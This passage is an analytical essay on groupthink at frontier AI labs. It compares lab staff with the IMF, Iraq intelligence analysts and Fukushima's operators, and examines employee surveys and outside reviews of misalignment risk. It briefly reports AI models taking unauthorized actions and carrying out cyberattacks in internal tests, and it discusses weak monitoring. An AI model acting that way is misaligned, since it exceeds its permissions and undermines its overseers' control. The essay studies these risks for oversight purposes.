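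OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

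The researchers may not have been the only influence on executives. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and safety incidents, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company bases its policy positions on what it observes in its own technology.

OpenAI also fired three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interprets the firings as a limit on how much dissent the company will tolerate, but the three may only have broken a rule that applies to everyone. Either way, the firings gave colleagues who were thinking of speaking out a new reason to be careful.

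Staff have no known success in persuading a lab not to train a more capable model. Their known successes all concern donations, laws and contracts. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, exactly a month after its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This was consistent with the statement, which did not ask companies to stop. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models, which Nolan attributes partly to concerns like those of the signatories.

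### Which labs keep their staff?

Retention figures come from companies that compile public information about people's careers. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of employees still at each lab two years after joining. Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each lab hired for every one who left.

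| Lab | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

Neither source gives figures for xAI. SignalFire's percentages are also old, since they describe people who joined by about spring 2023. Anthropic was very small then; in late 2022 it had only about forty people in its office. If SignalFire's sample included 100 people from Anthropic, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, far more than Anthropic's lead over DeepMind.

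The number of hires per departure is a poor measure of how many people leave, because it also rises when a lab hires faster. If Anthropic grew at its average rate in 2025, a ratio of 22 implies that about seven people left for every 100 employed at the start of the year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 per 100. OpenAI still lost a larger share of its staff, but the difference between the labs is smaller than the difference between their ratios.

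Good retention might mean that Anthropic employees are free to disagree and see no need to leave. It might also mean that few disagree, or that employees are waiting for their shares to vest. In the earlier example, a lab that was losing its dissenters would still retain 86% of its staff after two years, more than any lab in the table.

Most people who leave a lab probably do so for reasons other than concern about risk. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left because of rivals' pay, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Some missed the open-ended research DeepMind did before it concentrated on its Gemini models. Someone frustrated that Google is behind may want to build AI faster, so their departure could leave the remaining staff slightly more cautious on average.

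### How far can insiders be believed?

People who leave and speak out are not typical of a lab's staff, and the number of public resignations is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree with them. If 500 of a lab's 5,000 employees thought it should stop, and 1% of those 500 resigned publicly each year, the public would hear from five people. It would also hear from five if only 50 employees thought so and 10% of them resigned publicly.

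Current employees have reasons to keep quiet about disagreements. They may fear losing their jobs, friendships or shares, and confidentiality agreements may forbid them from explaining what worries them. Employees in Palisade's videos mentioned a milder pressure, saying that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products, so outsiders may hear less disagreement from DeepMind than exists there.

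Staff can also have reasons to publicise their fears. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and to invite regulation that would favour established companies. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people thought it was either a blunder or marketing. A blunder seems more likely, because few companies would choose to tell investors that they have no plan for controlling their future products. But Hubinger might also have spoken frankly because senior colleagues, including the chief executive, had already said similar things.

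Testimony is more convincing when people sacrifice or risk something to give it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares two months before they would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company as well. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. The employees in Palisade's videos risked displeasing their managers. But Palisade campaigns on AI risk, and employees who think the danger is exaggerated had little reason to take part.

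### Does growth dilute a shared outlook?

Rapid growth could weaken a shared worldview faster than dissenters leaving strengthens it. If a lab's research staff grows by 152% in a year, at least 60% of the staff at the end of that year are new. At OpenAI's growth rate the figure is 49%, and at DeepMind's it is 21%. Three former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

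Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) was the first to report that Dario Amodei was worried that new employees were joining for the money instead of the mission. The report relies on one unnamed source, and The Next Web describes the mockery that followed, including the engineer Gergely Orosz's remark that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. If the report is accurate, Amodei is worried about hires whom an outsider might see as a safeguard, because people who joined for the money have less reason to believe that the company must lead.

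These recruits can improve the company's judgment if they have their own opinions about risk. Someone who has never considered the question adds no information, and if they adopt the official view when asked, they only make it look more popular. In the earlier calculation, a large staff whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 counted as 3.3 independent people. Adding 20 recruits whose errors have four times the variance but are independent of everyone else's would raise that number to 8.3.

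Recruits from rival labs may be less independent than recruits from other industries. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". Someone who moves between these labs may see their old employer differently from their new colleagues, but share most of their assumptions about why AI development must continue. Salespeople, lawyers and security engineers from other industries are more likely to bring a new way of thinking about risk, though they may also defer more to researchers.

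Newcomers can affect a lab's decisions about risk only if the decision-makers hear from them. If five executives who have worked together since 2021 decide whether to release a model, hiring 5,000 more people does not make those five any less alike. Dissent sometimes reaches that level. Saachi Jain signed *Pacing the Frontier* as OpenAI's head of safety, and Christiano now sits on the company's safety committee. But Jain signed a statement that her employer endorsed, and Christiano previously worked at OpenAI, so neither is a newcomer with an unfamiliar view. The sceptics and the indifferent among the thousands of recent recruits may have had more influence on casual conversation among staff than on discussions among leaders.

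## What happened when other expert communities thought alike?

Official inquiries into three failures each found that well-informed experts had shared a mistaken assumption. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did not clearly warn of the 2008 financial crisis, American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Japan's nuclear industry was unprepared for the tsunami at Fukushima. People who led or wrote each inquiry blamed groupthink, Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's tendency to seek agreement rather than examine alternatives. The inquiries' evidence also points to fear, secrecy and commercial interest.

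### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The IMF's economists monitor member countries for signs of financial trouble. Many join through its Economist Program, which recruits people with new doctorates. The political scientist Bessma Momani reported in 2005 that the Fund's economists had trained mostly at American and British universities.

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examines the Fund's failure to warn of the crisis. It describes the staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists who thought that market discipline and self-regulation would keep banks out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. The model they used most in policy discussions represented money and asset markets only crudely.

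Evidence against these beliefs was available, but staff ignored or misread figures on credit growth, borrowing and household finances. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, warned in 2005 that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. The Fund's own financial stability reports described some of the dangers, but almost half of the survey respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used those reports.

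In an official response, the staff of the IMF (2011) said they had mentioned many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but misjudged how much these weaknesses mattered to the whole system. If so, they all weighed the facts wrongly, and a survey that asked whether they knew about each danger would have missed that error.

The evaluators blamed groupthink and "intellectual capture", meaning that staff deferred too much to the reputation and expertise of national authorities. An article on the economics site VoxEU summarizes a related finding that IMF economists had similar backgrounds and were unreceptive to contrary views. But the evaluators also blamed poor communication between departments and a fear of speaking out. Several senior staff thought that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong.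 Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reports that in a second evaluation, academics and national authorities thought the Fund's research reached predetermined conclusions.

Fear can make a group with varied opinions look unanimous, so the case does not isolate the effect of similar training. The evaluators say the relative importance of the causes is a matter of subjective judgment.

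They also found that high turnover made the problem worse. Staff new to a country knew too little about it to propose alternatives and felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit. Newcomers could help in March's simulation, but the IMF's experience suggests they also need enough knowledge and confidence to speak up.

### American intelligence on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded five months later. By July 2004 nobody had found such weapons, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

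The analysts who assessed Iraq before the war worked for several agencies, including the CIA, the State Department, the Energy Department and the armed forces, and had varied expertise. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the CIA trained its recruits, which bears more on socialization than on selection. New analysts spent eleven weeks in class, where instructors warned them about assumptions and biases. The committee thought the first lesson they neglected was to question one another.

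Analysts at all the intelligence agencies presumed that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. They had good reasons to suspect this, since Iraq had lied about its weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and its nuclear progress at that time had surprised them. Critics had also accused the agencies of failing to "connect the dots" before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agencies had relied heavily on information from United Nations inspectors, but analysts did not lower their confidence accordingly when the inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

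Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at a vaccine institute the estimate had named as a suspected site. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for artillery rockets, as Iraq claimed, but the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA. Analysts also assumed that informants who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant. They blamed the lack of clear evidence on Iraqi concealment, so a failed search could not change their minds.

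The committee also criticized "layering", in which analysts base one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty. The estimate said that Iraq might have as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it made in the previous year. Analysts based this largely on a judgment that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons, which they based largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck. If each of these three judgments had a 70% chance of being right, assuming the one it depended on was right, there was only a 34% chance that all three were right.

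The agencies wrote the estimate in less than three weeks and did not send it to a panel of outside experts for the usual review. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the committee that such a panel would have been "an amen chorus" because nobody outside had different views.

The committee blamed a "group think" presumption, weak management and the CIA's failure to share information. Most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, and American intelligence had no direct access to him. Doubts about his reliability did not reach most biological weapons analysts outside the CIA. Many analysts who seemed to confirm one another were repeating one informant's story, just as twenty employees might all rely on the same test.

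The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. However, Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence. Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) says the committee told "less than half the story". If pressure did contribute, analysts may have agreed less in private than they did on paper.

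### Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. A government agency, NISA, enforced the safety rules, and a separate commission wrote the guidelines. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations of the accident, including TEPCO's own. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, which held about 900 hours of interviews and hearings with more than 1,000 people.

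Kurokawa, who had chaired the commission, and Ninomiya describe the background to the failure in *Examining Regulatory Capture* (2018). Large Japanese companies and government bodies typically expected recruits to stay for life and promoted them by seniority. Even a highly skilled engineer would have found it hard to change employers mid-career. In Hirschman's terms, employees who disagreed had no easy exit, which also weakened their voice.

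Operators and regulators shared the belief that nuclear power was safe, which Kurokawa and Ninomiya call a "myth". The official guidelines did not cover a prolonged loss of power at a plant, and TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for one.

TEPCO had several warnings. After the safety commission revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, TEPCO's interim reports showed that four of the plant's reactors had very limited protection. TEPCO then postponed its final report from June 2009 to January 2016, and NISA tacitly agreed. In 2008, the company had received a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. According to *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), the criminal investigation and trials revealed that TEPCO's management had put off preparing for a tsunami.

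The commission mainly blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO lobbied against new rules that might disrupt its operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) adds that TEPCO had admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. Hiding problems is worse than sharing an honest mistake, and at least some people at TEPCO knew of the danger while managers chose to wait. Fukushima is therefore the weakest of the three cases as evidence about correlated belief.

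In an introduction to the commission's findings, Kurokawa blamed Japanese traits such as "reflexive obedience" and wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. Scientific American called the introduction "curiously abstract". The Onagawa nuclear plant is a good reason to doubt Kurokawa's argument, because national culture cannot explain why one Japanese company prepared for a large tsunami and another did not. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground after an engineer insisted.

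Japan replaced both regulatory bodies in 2012, but the new regulator may not be fully independent either. In 2026 the campaign group CNIC complained that the regulator accepts staff on loan from the companies it oversees.

### Does groupthink explain these failures?

Janis, a psychologist at Yale, published his theory of groupthink in 1972 and revised it in 1982. He compared disastrous American decisions, such as the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, with successful ones, such as the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe. He argued that groupthink arises in cohesive groups, whose members value belonging. The risk increases when a group works in isolation, has a leader who promotes a preferred answer, has no methodical way to compare options, or has members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. External threats and recent failures increase it further.

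Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take the morality of their cause for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Janis's theory only partly fits the three cases. He was mainly describing small groups that make decisions together, whereas the Iraq analysts worked for rival agencies, some of which withheld information from others. The analysts could share a presumption without any loyalty to one another. At the IMF, staff who feared for their careers did censor themselves, but more to protect those careers than from a wish to belong.

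Later tests supported only some parts of groupthink theory. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that teams whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, while cohesion made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) analysed historical accounts of ten government decisions and found that poor procedures and organization predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

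In a 1994 meta-analysis, Brian Mullen and colleagues found that group cohesion tended to harm decisions when it came from members' liking for one another, and to improve them when it came from commitment to the task. A lab whose staff believe in its mission could have either kind of cohesion, since colleagues who share a mission often become friends.

### The problem of studying only failures

Inquiries follow disasters, so like-minded groups that were right seldom appear in the evidence. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 expert communities are like-minded, and that 5% of communities fail badly in both the like-minded group and the rest. Investigators would find that 40 of the 50 failures, or 80%, happened in like-minded communities, even though thinking alike had made no difference.

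If like-mindedness instead doubled the failure rate from 5% to 10%, it would be present in 80 of 90 failures, or 89%. Three randomly chosen failures would all involve like-minded experts 51% of the time if like-mindedness had no effect, and 70% of the time if it doubled the failure rate. After reading three such inquiries, someone who first thought the two scenarios equally likely should therefore be only 58% confident that like-mindedness is harmful.

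Randall Peterson and colleagues (1998) avoided this problem by comparing the top management teams of seven large companies in successful and unsuccessful periods. Janis's description of groupthink fitted the failing teams fairly well. But successful teams also had some features of groupthink, including cohesion and strong, opinionated leaders. Some failing teams argued until they split into factions.

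Knowing the outcome can also distort how investigators interpret a decision. Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. To guard against this, the Senate committee's staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, tried to disregard what was discovered after the invasion until they had finished reviewing the earlier evidence. The committee asked whether that evidence supported the conclusions analysts had drawn from it, and noted that careful analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right.

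The history of Iraq's weapons shows that whether a shared belief gets called groupthink can depend heavily on whether it turns out to be right. If analysts had presumed in 1990 that Iraq was hiding a large weapons programme, they would have been right, and probably nobody would have accused them of groupthink. They adopted that presumption only after underestimating Iraq, and kept it when it was no longer true. AI researchers who shared a belief in scaling were also a like-minded group, and their main prediction has so far succeeded.

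### Do diverse teams make better judgments?

Research on ordinary teams, which covers successes as well as failures, finds a modest average link between diversity and performance. Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024) combined 615 reports and found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all positively related to team performance, but with average correlations below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, a team more diverse than the median has about a 53% chance of performing better than the median. The relationship was more positive for complex or creative tasks, and judging the risks of a new AI model is presumably complex.

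The type of diversity matters too. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Suzanne Bell and colleagues found that teams with a wider range of professional backgrounds performed slightly better, teams with more variety in race or sex performed slightly worse, and variety in age made no difference. Hans van Dijk and colleagues (2012) found that the negative result for demographic diversity appeared in subjective ratings of performance but not in more objective measures, and suggested that biased ratings may explain part of it.

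Some experiments suggest that people weigh evidence more carefully in mixed groups. Samuel Sommers (2006) had 29 mock juries of six people discuss the trial of a Black defendant. Juries with four white and two Black members talked longer, considered more facts and made fewer factual errors than all-white juries. White jurors were more careful in the mixed juries, so the benefit did not come only from what the Black jurors contributed. With so few juries, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect may not apply to subjects unrelated to race.

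Other results on group composition have been harder to reproduce. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) reported that groups with more women did better on a range of tasks, apparently because women scored higher on a test of reading other people's emotions. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found no such effect in three studies with 312 people, and concluded that members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues analyzed 22 studies, and their results again supported the original account.

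None of these measures directly shows whether people hold different assumptions. The IMF employed people from well over a hundred countries, but many of its economists had learned similar theories at similar universities. A lab could also hire people of many nationalities who all think the lab makes the world safer by being at the frontier.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement improves group decisions. They asked groups of three to choose between job candidates, and gave each person a share of the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, though the full set favoured the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start chose the right candidate more often than groups that agreed on a wrong one, even when nobody initially preferred the right candidate. This was because people who disagreed discussed the facts more thoroughly. A sceptic at an AI lab could therefore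 improve a decision even if they were wrong about the danger.

Political disagreement may help in a similar way. Feng Shi and colleagues (2019) found that Wikipedia articles, including those on science, were of higher quality when edited by a mix of liberals and conservatives than when their editors leaned one way. The study was observational, so better articles may have attracted a wider range of editors. But political diversity is closer than diversity of age or nationality to the differences in worldview that matter at a lab.

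### How similar are frontier labs?

| | IMF | US intelligence | Japan's nuclear industry | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Mostly macroeconomists | Analysts from several agencies | Lifelong employees | Narrow group at first at some labs, broader since |
| Shared assumption | Markets will restrain banks | Iraq is hiding weapons | A severe accident is very unlikely | At some labs, that their presence makes AI safer |
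| Error about the danger | Too low | Too high | Too low | Unknown |
| Outside challenge | Critics whom staff seldom cited | Inspectors whom analysts discounted | A captured regulator | Testers who rely on labs for access |
| Internal dissent | Risky for careers | Present, but often hidden from leaders | Rare | Often public |
| Official message | Confidence | Alarm | Confidence | Alarm at some labs |

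The closest parallel in recruitment is between the IMF and early Anthropic, which each hired from a narrow pool. The comparison is weaker for OpenAI and for any lab that has since hired thousands of people from other fields. There is too little evidence to make the comparison for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Iraq case shows that experts from several professions can share an error if they rely on the same sources.

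Lab researchers share a theory, as the IMF's economists did. But the IMF's faith in market discipline resembles the manageability belief more than the belief in scaling, because the manageability belief could also seem correct for years and then fail suddenly. Some IMF staff and national officials thought that stress tests of banks had encouraged complacency, because the tests typically missed knock-on effects and nobody explicitly discussed such limits. Safety tests that miss how a model behaves outside the test could similarly lead lab staff to overestimate their safeguards.

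Weak outside challenge is another similarity, though here the IMF is more like an outside AI evaluator than a lab. Its staff hesitated to contradict national authorities who had better data and many well-qualified economists. Government testers who depend on a lab for access and technical help could defer to it in the same way. An AI regulator could also be captured, as NISA was, although no single ministry both promotes and regulates the labs.

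Having several rival labs is less of a safeguard than it may seem. American intelligence also had rival agencies, and they still agreed on much of a mistaken case about Iraq's weapons. Experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq sought were for nuclear work, but the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Air Force disputed the judgement that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons. Specialists noticed weaknesses in the part of the case they knew best and accepted much of the rest. Lab staff could similarly each doubt the safeguard they understand best while trusting the others.

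Rivalry between the agencies also did not ensure that leaders heard about disagreements. The agencies had argued about the tubes since spring 2001, but the CIA's director told the committee he did not know of the dispute until September 2002. The CIA did not invite the Energy Department to join its tests of the tubes. A CIA analyst explained that the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Rivalry between AI labs would make a shared error less likely if the labs could examine one another's evidence and had no common interest in the same conclusion. At present they compete for the same researchers and customers, and keep much of their evidence secret.

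A more substantial difference is that many lab employees argue freely in public. IMF staff feared that disagreement would end their careers, and TEPCO's engineers could not easily move to another company, whereas AI researchers can often speak up or leave. A lab is therefore less likely to be able to hide a widespread belief among its staff that a particular model is unsafe, but this freedom offers less protection against assumptions that few employees question.

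These cases do not show that outsiders generally judge better than insiders. At TEPCO, people who had seen the tsunami calculation had better information than the public. In Iraq, the inspectors who visited the suspected sites were more accurate than analysts in Washington, who had secret reports but relied heavily on indirect evidence. At AI labs too, what staff observe directly deserves more trust than what they infer about future systems or rival companies.

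Some lab leaders publicly warn that AI could be catastrophic, whereas the IMF and TEPCO were reassuring. Such warnings make the labs' staff less likely to overlook the danger altogether, but they do not show that the staff's judgment is sound. The Iraq analysts also warned of a grave danger, and their shared error was to exaggerate it. They had been criticized for missing earlier threats, and they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. AI safety researchers could make a similar mistake if they took a model's good behaviour as proof that it was hiding its intentions. They could reasonably consider that possibility, but they would need to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

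## How can a lab's risk assessment depend less on like-minded staff?

Anthropic has several times asked a few employees whether a new model could do a researcher's job, and used their answers as safety evidence. The question matters because a model that could replace researchers might help build its successors faster than anyone can make them safe. If the employees share an error, it enters the company's official assessment directly.

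### Sixteen opinions

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each have a section on a survey of employees. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the company asked 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, and none thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

The best-documented survey concerned Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

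The key question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest available answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk very low.

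METR criticized the survey's design. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who all put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as 16 who all put it at 49%. In the survey's opening line, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might make people understate what the model could do.

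Following up only the alarming answers can also bias a survey, even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose 30 of 100 employees believe that a model meets a threshold, but a tenth of each side misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey records 34 people who say yes, seven of them by mistake. If the company questions everyone who said yes, those seven correct themselves and the total falls to 27, which is three too low because nobody questions the three who said no by mistake. Questioning a random sample from both sides would avoid this. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

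METR recommended a larger sample, and Anthropic can get one, since it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a separate study of how staff use Claude. But if employees' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 16 people to 132 raises the effective number of independent opinions only from 2.9 to 3.3.

Staff may also misjudge AI in the other direction. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced programmers how much AI tools had helped them. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. An error like this would make a lab overestimate a model's abilities and be too cautious about the model replacing researchers.

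In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied on test tasks to answer the same question, such as reproducing the results of research papers. xAI's risk management framework from that year lists an employee survey about future AI developments as something the company might publish. Test tasks depend less on staff opinion, but staff still choose the tasks and the pass marks, and the tasks stop being useful once models pass them all. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of research ability by August 2026, which made the company less sure of its "low" rating for automated research.

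### What did an outside reader add?

METR found that one of the five employees whom Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question, so it was wrong to say that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that Anthropic's report had not given. METR had run its own tests of the model, and in the months since its release, nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a field of research. Some of this evidence existed only because the model was already public. METR published its review in May, about three months after the release, so the review could check the release decision but not influence it.

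A lab's own reviewers can find mistakes too. Bowman, Wagner et al. published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025 with an internal review by two colleagues and an outside review. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also includes a review by Claude. Claude did not choose to work at Anthropic and has no shares in it, but the company trained it, so its errors may resemble those of the staff.

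In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Three METR researchers assessed the report's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its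 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating. Risk that is low because the safeguards work might stay low for the next model, but risk that is low because the model isn't capable enough will probably rise with each new one. A reader who saw only that Anthropic and METR both said "low" would have missed the reason.

The October review was fairly brief, and METR based it on Anthropic's internal report alone. A second METR team, which had far more access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI began to speed up the work. Anthropic had judged that its models had not reached this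 threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of them was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing when nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what a profit is. Without agreed methods, one group's judgment replaces another's, and the public has to trust both. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that some independent readers can see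 evidence that is too commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish.

### Asking people before they talk

The easiest remedy is to collect private estimates before anyone discusses the question. This prevents a confident manager from setting the group's estimate and leaves a record of who disagreed at the start. The first answers to the Opus 4.6 survey provided a record of early disagreement. The system card mentioned them, so outsiders knew that nearly a third of the participants had not chosen the lowest option.

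Discussion is still useful after people have answered alone. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. Averaging the answers of four groups gave a more accurate result than averaging thousands of individual first answers. A lab could copy this design by holding several small, independent discussions instead of one large meeting.

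But collecting estimates privately cannot remove an error that people already shared. The people in Buenos Aires had little reason to be wrong about the Eiffel Tower in the same way, whereas a lab's staff may have the same outlook as well as the same evidence.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Organizations that fear groupthink often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared people who argued a minority view because they held it with people the experimenters had told to argue it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. When people know that a critic is playing a role, they can treat the objections as a formality, and they know the objections will stop when the exercise ends.

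Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers, who worked on a decision in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement within a group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

An assigned critic is probably better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. An employee told to argue against a release may also find it safer to say what others privately think. But critics can only raise objections they can imagine. Someone who has always assumed that the company makes the world safer may argue skilfully that a test was too easy, but never ask whether the company should be training the model.

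Private estimates can help a lab find sincere dissenters. The employee with the highest estimate of the risk has a real disagreement to explain, and colleagues cannot dismiss it as role-play. But that employee might be mistaken, and a lab that always asks the most worried person to speak will encourage people to exaggerate. It would be better to hear from whoever gave the lowest estimate as well.

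### Betting on the answer

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. Although the markets had few traders and small prizes, their forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' own experts.

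Employees trading in Google's market, though, tended to overprice outcomes that were good for the company. This optimistic bias shrank over time, as experienced and successful traders bet against it and less skilled ones dropped out. An earlier study of the same market, by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers, found that traders were more optimistic after Google's share price had risen, and that people who sat near one another made similar trades. Market prices can therefore reflect a shared mood as well as shared knowledge, and this might be especially likely at an AI lab whose shares have just made many employees rich.

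A prediction market reduces optimism only if its bets resolve often enough for optimists to lose. After a few releases, traders could learn from bets on whether outsiders will break a safeguard within 90 days, but they could not learn this way from bets on human extinction. Lab staff might also be able to cause the events they bet on, so a lab would have to bar those who run a safeguard from profiting when it fails. Staff can also infer what their colleagues think from a visible price, so a lab that also wanted private estimates would have to collect them before the market opened.

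### Can opponents agree on what would change their minds?

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for two months of structured debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind.

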